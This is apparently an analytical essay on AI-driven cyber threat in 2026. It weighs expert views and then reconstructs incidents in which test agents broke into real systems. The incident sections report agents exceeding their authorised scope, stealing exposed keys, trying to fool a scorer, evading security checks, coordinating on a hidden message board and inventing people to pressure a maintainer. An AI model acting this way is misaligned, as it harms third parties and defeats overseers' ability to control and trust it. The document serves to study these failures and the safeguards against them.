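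People who disagree about the burden of proof often disagree about how to treat an unknown probability. Someone worried about catastrophe can argue that a 1% chance of losing $300 billion is an expected loss of $3 billion, which would justify substantial spending on prevention. A sceptic can reply that the 1% figure has no basis. If every plot that nobody can rule out is assigned a 1% chance, governments will have to pay for precautions against all of them.

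It seems fairest to require more evidence for more demanding measures. Isolating test systems from the internet takes little effort, and the July incidents are enough to justify it. Slowing a whole industry would require much larger sacrifices, so Amodei owes the public more evidence than he gave in September. Publishing a complete plan of attack would help attackers, but he could show one to governments and independent experts and let them judge whether it would work. Amodei also has a practical reason to want this scrutiny. As Brenner argued, an exaggerated example gives opponents an easy excuse to dismiss the larger warning, including the parts that are true.

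### How far the doubt goes

Almost all of these sceptics accept that AI makes some difference to security. Sabin said everyone agrees that AI is making cyberattacks "faster, cheaper and more capable", while the tactics are still ones defenders know well. Guerrero-Saade said the summer's hacks were worth taking seriously.

Not everyone accepts all of this. Hutchins agrees that attackers are getting faster but sees little evidence that generative AI is the reason. CrowdStrike measures how long attackers take to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average had been falling since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and was down to 29 minutes in 2025. Hutchins also thinks most criminals have not adopted AI, "at least not yet", because they can buy ready-made tools that are cheaper and work better.

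The security writer Davi Ottenheimer likes Hutchins's conclusions but not his reasoning. In flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, he objected that Hutchins trusts CrowdStrike's timings but dismisses its figure of an 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled attackers, although both come from the same press release. The trend began before 2022, so something other than ChatGPT started it, but AI may have contributed to it since. Hutchins was also describing criminals' habits as of September 2026, which could change quickly.

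Of the four outcomes, Martin, Notch and Dhamani doubt the lasting network and the internet-scale disruption. Dhamani's point about the variety of systems on the internet applies mainly to the disruption. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, noted that a swarm, unlike an ordinary botnet, needs models and computing power, which makes both outcomes harder to achieve. These objections don't rule out a major failure at one widely used supplier, because causing one wouldn't require an attacker to defeat every kind of system or keep control of millions of machines.

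Hutchins's doubt seems to extend to that outcome. He stopped WannaCry and knows how far an automated attack can spread, but he expects AI to continue a decades-long trend rather than cause a "cyber-apocalypse". According to Johnson, the group of professionals that includes Guerrero-Saade holds a similar view. They regard AI attacks on critical infrastructure as either technically impossible or largely manageable with established methods. "Largely manageable" is easier to defend than "technically impossible", because people have attacked power grids without AI.

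The mathematician Cathy O'Neil belongs in neither group, though she is often scathing about AI doom. In *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026), she doubts that AI will kill everyone, partly because stories about it assume agents that work smoothly, while real ones make mistakes all the time. But she thinks AI companies have built something that "can take down the internet". Taking the internet down is easier than taking it over, because agents wouldn't need to control anything afterwards.

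Because of these differences, if agents helped cause a major supplier failure in 2027, it would count against Hutchins's view but would not weaken Martin's objection to Amodei.

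## The view that agents mainly make familiar attacks faster and cheaper

A third group of experts expects agents to cause serious harm in the next year or so, but nothing like a takeover of the internet. They think most of the harm will come from people deliberately using agents to cause it. They also think the danger is growing mainly because agents make attacks faster, more numerous and easier to carry out, and much less because agents invent new kinds of attack. The NCSC takes this view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judging that AI probably won't change what hostile groups want, but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them operate on a larger scale.

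Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, calls this effect "attack compression". The term covers any reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an attacker needs for at least one step of an intrusion. This is a much lower bar than autonomy. An agent that writes convincing emails to a company's staff has compressed the attack, even if a person does all the rest.

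### Why attackers may gain first

Bliss, England and Vigna (2026), in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. Nadya Bliss heads a national security institute at Arizona State University, Paul England is a former Microsoft engineer, and Giovanni Vigna directs an institute for AI agents in cybersecurity at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The US National Academies, which advise the country on science and engineering, published the paper in June as a "rapid expert consultation", a quick assessment without formal findings or recommendations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack about a month later, so the paper could not cover it.

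Proponents of this view note that attackers have long had an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard all of them. They argue that AI makes this worse because it speeds up attackers' work more than defenders'. AI lets attackers find flaws, write exploits and deceive staff in fewer steps. Defenders have to monitor systems, check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything, and these jobs are harder to speed up.

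Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, gave a more detailed explanation in September, as the journalist Alexander Martin reported. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, while defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack may also have almost no consequences for the attacker, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which takes time.

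The consultation also warns that AI's abilities in this field are improving faster than anyone can measure them. Experts have not agreed on how to test AI systems at attack or defence, or how to track changes over time. Testing is harder because the systems don't behave the same way every time and come with no guarantees. A test gives only a rough estimate of how often a model will succeed, and that estimate may be poor if conditions change. Without good measurements, governments can't easily tell whether their precautions are too weak or too strong. The lack of measurements also limits the consultation's own forecast, which depends more on reasoning about how attackers and defenders work than on any measured balance between them.

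National Academies authors list several ways to buy time. Companies could restrict access to their strongest models, and governments could control exports of AI hardware. Either could also limit distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bliss and colleagues don't expect these measures to work for long, because developers in several countries release open-weight models. In *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), Bliss told ASU News that limiting a model's release is not enough.

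That time would be used to strengthen defences. In the long run, Bliss and colleagues hope AI will let organisations look for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders continuously rather than occasionally. Defenders could then have the advantage, because they can see far more of their own systems than an attacker can. England said the main task was "to shorten the interval between these two regimes" (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). The consultation describes the transition as a challenge for the next several years. If that is right, attackers will be ahead for the whole of the near term.

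History gives some reason to doubt that the transition will happen by itself. When people rushed to connect computers to the internet in the late 1990s, they neglected security, partly because it was harder to measure than new features. It took major incidents to bring about safer programming, reporting rules and cyber insurance.

### How speed and cost lead to harm

Faster attackers can put an organisation at risk even if it installs patches as quickly as before. When a software maker discloses a flaw, it usually publishes a patch. An organisation is exposed from the moment attackers have a working exploit until it installs that patch. Suppose installation takes 14 days. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, they are too late. If they need 10 days, the organisation is exposed for four days, and if they need three, it is exposed for 11.

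Attackers were winning more of these races before today's agents existed. Google's researchers put the average time to exploitation at 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. (The average can be negative because attackers use some flaws before a patch is available.) Most of the fall therefore has other causes, as Hutchins would expect, but AI now seems to be adding to it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was "measurably changing" how fast people discover and exploit flaws. In the third quarter of 2026, the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, as Pogorelec reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a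 week of disclosure* (2026).

Cheaper attacks also make more targets worth attacking. In an invented example, a gang has a 2% chance of getting £20,000 out of a small firm, so an attempt is worth £400 on average. If each attempt takes £2,000 of a skilled person's time, the gang will leave the firm alone. If an agent can carry out the same attack for £50, with the same chance of success, the gang makes an average of £350 per attempt and has a reason to attack every similar firm it can find.

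Koch expects this to hurt the *Mittelstand*, the small and medium-sized companies that make up much of German industry. Many were once too small to justify a tailored attack, and they often have nobody watching their networks at night. Koch cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 57% of smaller firms said a security problem could well put them out of business.

Third, attackers need fewer skilled people. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis of the intrusion Anthropic reported in November 2025, concluded that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools could do much of the work of an advanced team. Koch doesn't expect every petty criminal to become an expert as a result. Criminals are more likely to buy the skill in a package, as they already buy other tools. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes an underground market in which specialised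 vendors are lowering the cost of an attack and the skill it requires.

These three effects reinforce each other. Koch's example is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that became public in 2026. An outsider can't use it, but someone with limited access to a machine can use it to take full control. If agents make that first access easier to gain, existing flaws of this kind become more dangerous.

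A campaign that began on 31 August 2026 combined all three. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) recounts findings by the security company GreyNoise that a single operator set a few hundred agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, and the software's flaws had been public for four days. The agents broke into their first real victim in under four hours, and the next morning they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

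In May, Koch had predicted that more attackers would be able to run multi-step campaigns in 18 to 36 months. One operator ran such a campaign about four months later. A single campaign doesn't show that many others can do the same, but it does make Koch's timetable look cautious. The agents also didn't follow an instruction to avoid 28 countries, so even when a person is clearly responsible for an attack, it may include actions that person didn't want.

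The number of break-ins can still be a poor measure of harm. A criminal with access to 395 organisations has to find something worth stealing or disrupting in each, then collect the money without being caught. Agents may help with these steps too, but if they help less than with the break-ins, losses will grow more slowly than the number of victims.

### Monitoring, dependence and resilience

If people can attack more often and more cheaply, some attacks will get through. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the think tank Carnegie Europe in July 2026, argued that European rules are poorly designed for this because they focus on checking products before sale. An agent is more likely than a conventional program to behave differently after passing such a check, because its behaviour depends on the tools and data it is given. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that the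 agent reads. The agent may then send out confidential files using access its owner gave it, so the attacker doesn't have to break in.

Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore want organisations to monitor and restrict agents while they work, much as Hartman recommended, and to be able to suspend them. Such controls don't apply to a criminal's own agents, but Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that those agents often depend on outside services such as cloud computing, hosting and payments. Authorities could cut off access to these services.

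Csernatoni and Pawlak also worry that Europe depends on American models. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which in practice disabled them for all customers. A European hospital or bank that relied on such a model for its defence could lose access overnight because of a decision in Washington. They recommend that Europe invest in its own AI defences and concentrate on absorbing attacks and recovering from them, since it is unlikely to match American or Chinese offensive power.

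Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader case for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on making models safe or keeping them away from dangerous users. In cybersecurity, resilience includes tested backups, alternative suppliers, and hospitals that can keep treating patients when their computers are down. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an agent acting without human direction.

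Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. That may be true of AI's benefits, but it is less reassuring about attacks, because slow institutions could delay defence much more than attack. In the August campaign, for example, the schools may well have needed a budget committee's approval to replace their software, while the operator needed no such approval to act. This difference is a further reason to start building resilience early.

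### When speed becomes a difference in kind

People who fear something worse can accept most of this and still object to the word "familiar". They say that if attacks become too fast for anyone to respond in time, defenders face a new kind of problem. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) give the example of a power grid that may have to isolate a damaged substation within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading. No person can decide that quickly, so a machine has to. But Chismon said in September that AI agents were not yet ready to be relied on for defence.

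Patching may be reaching a similar limit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it, early enough to have exploited it well before the public patch. Open-source projects usually share news of a flaw with a few trusted people while they prepare a patch. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, this practice may no longer be safe. According to Amazon, attackers tried in October to exploit two leaked flaws in the programming language PHP 12 hours before the fix came out, so even organisations that install patches immediately would have been exposed.

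So speed can make a difference in kind to one defence but not to all. Dividing up a network, restricting what each account can open and keeping backups can limit the damage even when an attack uses an unknown flaw, though they can't guarantee keeping an intruder out. Csernatoni and Pawlak partly agree with those who are alarmed. They expect people to keep choosing the aims of attacks, but they think agents change the structure of the threat because one person can run thousands of them and investigators may struggle to tell who is responsible. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, also uses stronger language than the agency's annual review, though "step change" describes what AI can do, not the harm it has done.

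Sceptics object that organisations with good security gain from AI too. The NCSC partly agrees and expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, as Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Defenders own their networks, so they can install sensors, make changes and decide what counts as normal behaviour. When the British government tried AI on its own live systems, it found hundreds of possible weaknesses that it could then repair. But the NCSC warned that defenders will keep this advantage only if they invest in it.

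In July a researcher at the security company VulnCheck said AI was helping people find vulnerabilities more than exploit them, according to Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. This supports the sceptics, but 1% of a fast-growing total can still be a growing number, and the figure excludes the older flaws and stolen passwords behind most successful attacks. By November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though none used new weaknesses, Alexander Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

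The sceptics' objection is more convincing when applied to a bank than to a school. A bank can pay people to run defensive agents and act on what they find, but small utilities, hospitals and town councils often can't. Well-run organisations could therefore become safer while the total number of victims rises.

The middle view has its own weakness, because people can describe almost any attack afterwards as a faster version of an old one. To be testable, it has to predict quantities, such as a yearly rise in the number of serious incidents and a larger share of small victims. If criminals use agents widely through 2027 and neither increases, the sceptics will have the better case. A hugely damaging attack that no person ordered would support Amodei's side.

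| | Internet-scale damage is possible within a year | The danger is exaggerated | Familiar attacks get faster and cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes expected** | A lasting network of agents or internet-scale disruption could happen | Ordinary breaches continue; some sceptics allow for a major supplier failure | Many more ordinary breaches, with a higher risk of a major failure |
| **Main threat** | Unsanctioned attacks and self-sustaining agents | Careless AI companies and attackers using established methods | Misuse by criminals and states |
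| **Could agents keep a network running against defenders?** | Perhaps by 2027 | Nobody has shown how | Serious harm doesn't depend on it |
| **How much does speed matter?** | Beyond some point, defenders can't respond | Established controls can mostly cope | A great deal, especially for weaker organisations |
| **What should come first?** | Slower AI development and better-aligned models | Proper sandboxes and companies that answer for their products | Better basic security and resilience |

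## What the break-ins during safety tests show when safeguards were off

Amodei treats the break-ins of summer 2026 as a warning about stronger agents, while many sceptics blame careless testing. The agents were being tested on hacking, and most of them are known to have lacked some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. If those conditions fully explain the break-ins, we can learn little from them about the coming year. Findings since published by the companies and their investigators show that the conditions explain much of what happened, but not all of it.

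### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task names a program and a flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. Many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because some flaws don't give an attacker a way in. The test's developers put the share at about 30–40%, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

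About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size that was already available to the public. OpenAI ran both without classifiers to measure their full ability. It also left out the standing instructions to stay within bounds and the second model that reviews risky actions, both of which its products have. But some safeguards remained, because as far as METR could tell, neither was a "helpful-only" model, the kind that developers make without training it to refuse.

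The first incidents happened in May, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed without internet access, so it tried to break into an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later an agent that lacked a file for another task used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for it. Others found the notes and added their own. By late May some agents were reaching the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had seen signs of this and of the notes.

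A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI then found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

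OpenAI then started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. About 1,200 eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. The agents spent days trying to fool this scorer, which OpenAI had never set up.

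The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of earlier test runs or clues to how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They reached 41 production servers, gained administrator-level control of part of the network, and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

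Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had resumed attacking its internal network. An alert about that activity on 19 July led staff to stop the tests, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

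OpenAI's first account left many questions open. Two days later its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident, Fortune (2026) reported. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and to release the details of the incident for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Marcus Hutchins called the announcement publicity first and "a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Fuller accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its investigation with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

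### What the outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The investigators had a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Together these covered just over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

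Three people could not read all of this in six days, so they had Sol agents do most of the reading. Those agents made errors that METR thinks a careful person would have avoided, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case their analysis did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied about the records, though nobody caught it doing so.

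The figure of about 1,200 agents is fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it. The figures on motives are less reliable, because they come from AI classifications that nobody had time to inspect carefully.

OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information, although METR reported no important removals beyond those it marked. The agreement excluded the training runs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the effectiveness of its safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that some drafting decisions were influenced by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but it shows almost nothing about whether OpenAI's usual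 protections would have stopped them.

### The other disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed. The models had their safety training but not the usual classifiers and monitoring. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environments.

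In the most serious case, a made-up target happened to share its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

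The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a single incident involving models from two companies. The institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with the developers' classifiers off and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

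In Meta's case, a model broke into a company that Meta has not named and altered its internal systems, according to CTV News. Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had given the model internet access by accident. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular.

Irregular's tests produced at least two more cases. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident with OpenAI's models. The model attacked a real site that shared its name with another made-up target, according to a passage from OpenAI's disclosure quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test, according to another post by Willison (2026).

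| Case | Safeguards off | Internet access | Test runs | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI models at Hugging Face** | Classifiers, product instructions, review of risky actions, monitoring of reasoning | Not granted; agents got out | Tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 attacked | 41 production servers, private code, credentials | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
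| **Anthropic models, three cases** | Classifiers and monitoring | Open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 | Systems of three organisations, including a live database | Anthropic, in a later review |
| **Anthropic and OpenAI models at AISI** | Classifiers | Granted on purpose | 10 of 122 | Real people and an open-source project; the worst attempts failed | AISI's security team |
| **Meta model** | Not stated | Open by mistake | No figure given | One company's internal systems | Irregular |
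| **OpenAI models at Irregular** | Not stated | Open by mistake | No figure given | A real website | Irregular |

Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all had incidents in tests by one company, Irregular, so these cases are not independent. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The four companies' disclosures are therefore much weaker evidence of how often containment fails than four separate failures would be. They are better evidence about the models, because models from all four developers broke into real systems once they could reach them.

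Anthropic's figure works out at about one run in 23,500 and AISI's at one in 12, but the two rates are hard to compare. Anthropic searched a large archive of tests, most of them in environments without an internet connection, while every AISI run had internet access and a hard task to solve. In AISI's exercise, the unsanctioned actions appeared in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and in one of Sol's 35. At OpenAI, most agents never found the message board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. An agent's surroundings evidently made a large difference, so no single rate describes how likely an AI agent is to do this.

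### The argument from disabled safeguards

People who discount the break-ins argue that nobody uses AI this way. OpenAI chose a test that, according to its first statement, "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". It removed the classifiers, set some tasks that nobody could solve, and let some agents use far more computing power than its products allow. OpenAI found that the more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the message board. An ordinary customer could hardly reproduce all these conditions. AISI also wrote that its test conditions did not reflect how the public accesses these models, and that there was no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

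This argument is strong against the conclusion that a chatbot subscriber's agent is about to attack a stranger. It also helps explain the Irregular cases, in which the models had instructions to attack and false information about where they were.

A hacking test may have made the July attack worse, but the habits behind it had already appeared at OpenAI in May, in tasks that involved no hacking. The agents that first left messages and looked for a way onto the internet had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet and find a scientific file. On 26 May, in training work unrelated to the later attack, agents used other people's exposed keys to write to Hugging Face. Dead links and missing files are also common in ordinary office work.

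Running agents without safeguards is normal inside an AI company, though unusual for customers. OpenAI wrote that its research work often runs without the safeguards it puts on products. Developers must test a model to learn which safeguards it needs, and they have their newest and strongest models long before anyone else does. Cotra's forecast of a hidden group of agents is about this setting, so what the July agents did is direct evidence about that threat, and the safeguards on ChatGPT are irrelevant to it.

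Attackers can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from other developers, including open ones, will "soon reach comparable capabilities". The July agents worked out for themselves that Hugging Face was worth attacking, but a criminal could name the target, so the agent wouldn't need to go beyond its instructions.

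### What OpenAI's claim about its guardrails rests on

In its technical report, OpenAI says that the conditions were unusual, but also states in a heading that the guardrails on its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It supports this with several checks, all made after the event.

The best support comes from the classifiers. OpenAI reports that in its evaluations the classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. This is easy to believe, since ExploitGym consists of writing attacks. METR did not test the claim but thought it likely that the classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions. Because of the classifiers, METR's investigators also had trouble using Sol on the records until OpenAI turned them off for the investigators. But a customer with ordinary classifiers could not have run ExploitGym at all, and OpenAI's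 check does not cover the harder case of an agent that begins with an innocent task and turns to hacking partway through, like the one with the spreadsheet.

OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding a product's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of what it was without them, a large effect for a measure that takes little effort. However, OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and gave only the relative fall, not the actual rates.

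A hundredfold reduction may still leave a problem when a company runs very large numbers of agents. In a hypothetical case where 5% of 50,000 agents would go out of bounds without the usual instructions, the reduction would cut the number from 2,500 to 25. Those 25 would be far less capable than 2,500, but in July a single agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

Further evidence comes from "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need special permission and blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. It doesn't have to catch everything, because one flag can be enough to stop an agent if someone acts on it. But OpenAI recommends auto-review to customers as an optional mode, so some customers' agents may not have it.

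Finally, OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In July this monitoring covered many of OpenAI's training runs but not these tests. While investigating the incident, OpenAI also made its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. They might still miss an attack that looks different.

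Another weakness of replaying old records is that the agents in them can't react to being blocked. A live agent might have given up or tried something else, so a replay can't show how many would have found a way around auto-review. METR found that the July agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies, usually when a check blocked their next step.

The claim is also about detection, and OpenAI had already detected warning signs. A team saw the messages and the internet use in late May, and staff traced an alarm on 27 June to the right test. The attack on Hugging Face went ahead because nobody who understood these signs had both the information and the authority to stop the tests, a problem that better monitors alone would not have fixed.

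So the claim is probably true of a customer who asks one of OpenAI's products to do ExploitGym's tasks. It is unproven for agents that start hacking while doing other work, and it has little bearing on OpenAI's own research. Anthropic makes a similar claim, that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, but doesn't describe any test of this. A guardrail that had been running in July and stopped the agents would be much better evidence than either company has.

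### Did the agents do as they were told?

Sceptics such as Sundararajan and Misra argue that the agents pursued the goal people gave them. The Hugging Face records only partly support this. The agents were pursuing the test result that OpenAI had asked for, but they had been instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Attacking another company went against those instructions rather than following them too literally.

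Many agents wrote in their chain of thought that the attack was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that took the attack to be an intended part of the task, though it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, and a chain of thought is an imperfect guide to what drives a model. Still, a misunderstanding of the instructions is not a good explanation when an agent writes down a limit and then crosses it.

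A few agents refused to go as far as the rest. One saw what the others were doing, judged it malicious and stayed out. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent kept using stolen keys but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent asked the message board whether it should email a real researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation. Neither METR nor OpenAI gives a full count of the refusals, which were clearly rare. But the agents that refused had the same training and much the same instructions as the rest, so the task did not force the others to attack.

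The refusals did not protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents kept working when one dropped out. No agent alerted a person, and METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that it wasn't their job, or that they could see no way to do it, and did not look for one. OpenAI had given the agents no obvious way to report a problem, and providing one would be easier than improving their judgement.

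OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks most agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. METR had AI classifiers examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers marked 97 as seeking information about the scorer, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and METR found the first two hard to separate. Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test, with no sign of a grudge against Hugging Face.

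Selfish cheating does not explain all of the agents' behaviour, however. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results might help the others. One wrote that its group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary", meaning that it was now serving the group more than its own task. An OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that training agents to collaborate could have led them to treat requests from strangers as instructions. If so, one bad idea can spread through a large group of agents even if each started with a harmless goal. In one example that OpenAI found, an agent had decided against an unauthorised action on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

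It is fairer to say of the Irregular cases that Claude did as it was told. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access and had set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the early part of each run, but less so once there were signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but did not stop. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026.

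Anthropic's newest model and Google's Gemini did stop when they concluded their targets were real. This suggests developers can train models to behave better in this situation. The evidence is weak because nobody ran the models under the same conditions, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from its three cases. It also says that even its newest model went further than it should have before stopping.

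AISI's case falls between the two. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and an error in some prompts led them to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The institute is still unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

In these tests, agents pursued the result they were assigned and often treated the limits on their work as obstacles. That behavior can be explained without assuming the agents had ambitions of their own. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to stay within bounds just because its goal is harmless.

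### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its files. In August it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI said it was now rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and was developing training to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

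The company also began to monitor the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as Sol with access to tools, and it made this monitoring a requirement. The most severe alerts now reach staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than any technical change, because it makes pausing the default.

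Other testers have made similar changes. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is introducing live monitoring of tests. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also halted training for a time, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

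OpenAI is also changing the environment its agents run in. Under the plan in its technical report, the riskiest work will have no direct or indirect internet access and can use only a restricted service that supplies stored web content. Other research may be allowed to fetch live pages case by case. The company is adding separate layers of isolation so that a flaw in one supporting service, like the one the July agents exploited, would not be enough for agents to escape.

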